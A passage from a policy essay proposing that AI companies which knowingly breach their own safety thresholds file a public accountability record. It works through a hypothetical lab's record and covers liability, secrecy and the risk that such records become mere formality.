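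The company then sets out what it will do for the people it has wronged, what compensation is available if the model causes harm, and what penalty it accepts. It should put the money under someone else's control before the release, because it might be unable to pay after a catastrophe and unwilling to pay if there is none.

Finally, someone outside the company compares the forecasts with what happened. Anthropic's promise to look back at its internal decisions is a start, but a company should not be the only judge of its own forecasts.

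The moral residue would remain even if everyone eventually agreed that the breach was right. The company would have nothing more to prove about its evidence or the alternatives, but it would still owe an admission and repair because it had broken a promise and endangered people without asking them.

| Item | What it is for | When it is written | What may be sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and admission | Residue | Before the release | Nothing |
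| Evidence and probabilities | Justification | Before | Dangerous details and confidential sources, but not the probabilities |
| Alternatives | Justification | Before | Confidential replies |
| Deciders, interests and dissent | Both | Before | Names of objectors who ask for this |
| Absolute risk and who bears it | Both | Before | Technical details of an attack |
| Time limit and return | Justification | Before; confirmed on return | Nothing |
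| Repair, compensation and penalties | Residue | Terms set before; offers made within days; accounts within a year | Private details of those who receive payments |
| Comparison with events | Mainly justification; may increase what is owed | Within a year | As for the evidence |

Lab A should file the complete record with the outside body before the release, and tell the relevant regulator at the same time. It has six weeks in which to do this, whereas a nuclear operator may have to act first and report afterwards. Within five days of the release, it should publish everything except the sealed parts, so that its staff, customers and the public learn of the breach while they can still do something about it.

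The company should not be the only holder of the sealed parts. A government body that already protects dangerous biological information, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could keep one copy, and the independent reviewer could keep another if it had secure enough storage. Courts and investigators should be able to see the sealed parts, and the holders should be able to unseal a passage without the company's consent once the reason for secrecy has gone. Anthropic's practice of disclosing each redaction would be worth copying, because it would show readers how much was missing.

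### A short record for Lab A

The example below assumes, as before, that either unprotected model alone adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, that both together add 2.2, and that Rival B is certain to release its model in six weeks unless stopped. A successful breach keeps Rival B's unprotected model off the market for the five months until Lab A's safeguard is ready and for a year after that. Over those 17 months, the added risk is about 2.6 points if Lab A waits, because Rival B's model is on the market for all but the first six weeks. If Lab A releases its model, the added risk is about 0.8 points if that stops Rival B and 2.9 if it does not. The other details are invented.

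| Item | Lab A's entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold and admission | We promised not to release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons until a named safeguard passed outside tests. It has not passed, and we are releasing the model. This breaks our promise. We have not revised the threshold, because we want it to bind our next model. |
| Evidence and probabilities | We put the chance of stopping Rival B at 30%. Over the next 17 months, we estimate the added risk of a catastrophic attack at 2.6% if we wait for our safeguard and 2.3% if we release now (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 2.9). Our main evidence is a leaked launch schedule and a remark by one of Rival B's investors that it might delay if we launched first. |
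| Alternatives | We asked Rival B to wait, and it refused. We wrote to the government three weeks ago and have had no answer. We rejected a release to vetted customers only, because we thought it would not affect Rival B's plans. |
| Deciders, interests and dissent | Five directors voted for the release and two against. Four of the five own shares. Our head of biosecurity also objected. She put the chance of success at 10%, which would make the risk from releasing 2.7%, slightly more than the 2.6% from waiting. |
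| Absolute risk and who bears it | If Rival B stays off the market, our model adds about 0.8 percentage points to the risk over five months, or 1 chance in 120. The public bears this risk, and we did not ask for its consent. |
| Time limit and return | We will withdraw the model in five months if the safeguard has not passed, and immediately if Rival B cancels or a regulator tells us to. The weights will stay on our servers. |
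| Repair, compensation and penalties | Outside trustees will receive all our profits from the release, which we expect to be $400 million, for disease detection and for compensating victims. Staff who joined because of the threshold may leave with a year's pay, and customers may cancel. We will not contest a fine for the breach. |
| Comparison with events, added by the reviewer after a year | Rival B launched two weeks late, without the safeguard. The delay was due to a technical fault. Investigators found no sign that Rival B had considered waiting. The safeguard was a month late, and Lab A took the model offline for that month. Nobody has traced an attack to either model. |

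The entry on probabilities would probably surprise readers most. Lab A is releasing a dangerous model even though it believes the plan will probably fail. It thinks the gamble is worthwhile because success would bring a large benefit, but Primoratz would reject those odds at once. A director who had to sign that entry might well reconsider the release.

The dissent matters as much as the board's estimate. At the board's 30% chance of success, the release lowers the risk, and at the dissent's 10% it slightly raises it. The break-even chance is about one in seven, because compared with waiting, a failed release adds about 0.3 points of risk and a successful one removes about 1.8. The case for the release therefore depends entirely on how reliable an investor's remark was.

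Rival B's launch does not by itself prove the board's estimate wrong, because a plan with a 30% chance of success fails seven times out of ten. The stronger criticism is that the board based the estimate on so little evidence. The absence of an attack does not prove that the release was safe either, because on these figures the most likely outcome was no attack, whatever Lab A did.

If Lab A's release had led Rival B to give up its launch, the last entry would look much better for Lab A. But Lab A would still owe the money to the trustees and the admission to everyone else.

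### Lawsuits, secrets and ritual

Lab A's lawyers would probably object to the first line, because a signed admission would help anyone who sued the company. They might advise the board to write as little as possible, or to send everything through lawyers to keep it confidential.

Aviation has partly solved this problem for honest mistakes. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations. AI regulators should likewise exclude knowing breaches, because otherwise a developer could obtain immunity just by reporting what it had done.

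A narrower protection makes more sense. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages so that investigators can write freely, but victims can still prove their case with other evidence. Legislators could protect the outside reviewer's comparison in the same way and still allow the company's own admission as evidence. They could also make keeping no record more expensive than keeping a damaging one, for example by letting a court assume that missing evidence would have counted against the company.

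Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A detailed account of what the model can do might help an attacker, and publishing Rival B's stolen plans might be illegal. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy that they can present as safety reasons, and sometimes both kinds of reason are genuine, as they may have been when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. Sealed copies let an outside reviewer check the claims, but the public must then trust that reviewer. It would help if the reviewer had to say publicly whether the sealed evidence supported the company's conclusion, and whether any redaction served only to spare the company embarrassment.

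The record might also become a formality. A compliance department could produce a document for each breach that expresses regret in stock language and announces a donation to charity. The directors would sign it without thinking hard about the decision, and some might feel that signing had settled the matter.

No form can make people sincere, but some requirements are hard to satisfy with stock phrases, such as making numerical forecasts that can turn out to be wrong or giving up profits to trustees. The NRC's requirement to mention earlier similar events would also help, because a company filing its third record would have to list the first two and explain why it was having another emergency. The outside body should then ask whether the threshold still restrains the company at all. If it doesn't, the company should stop publishing it as a commitment, and regulators should set a limit that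 the company cannot waive.
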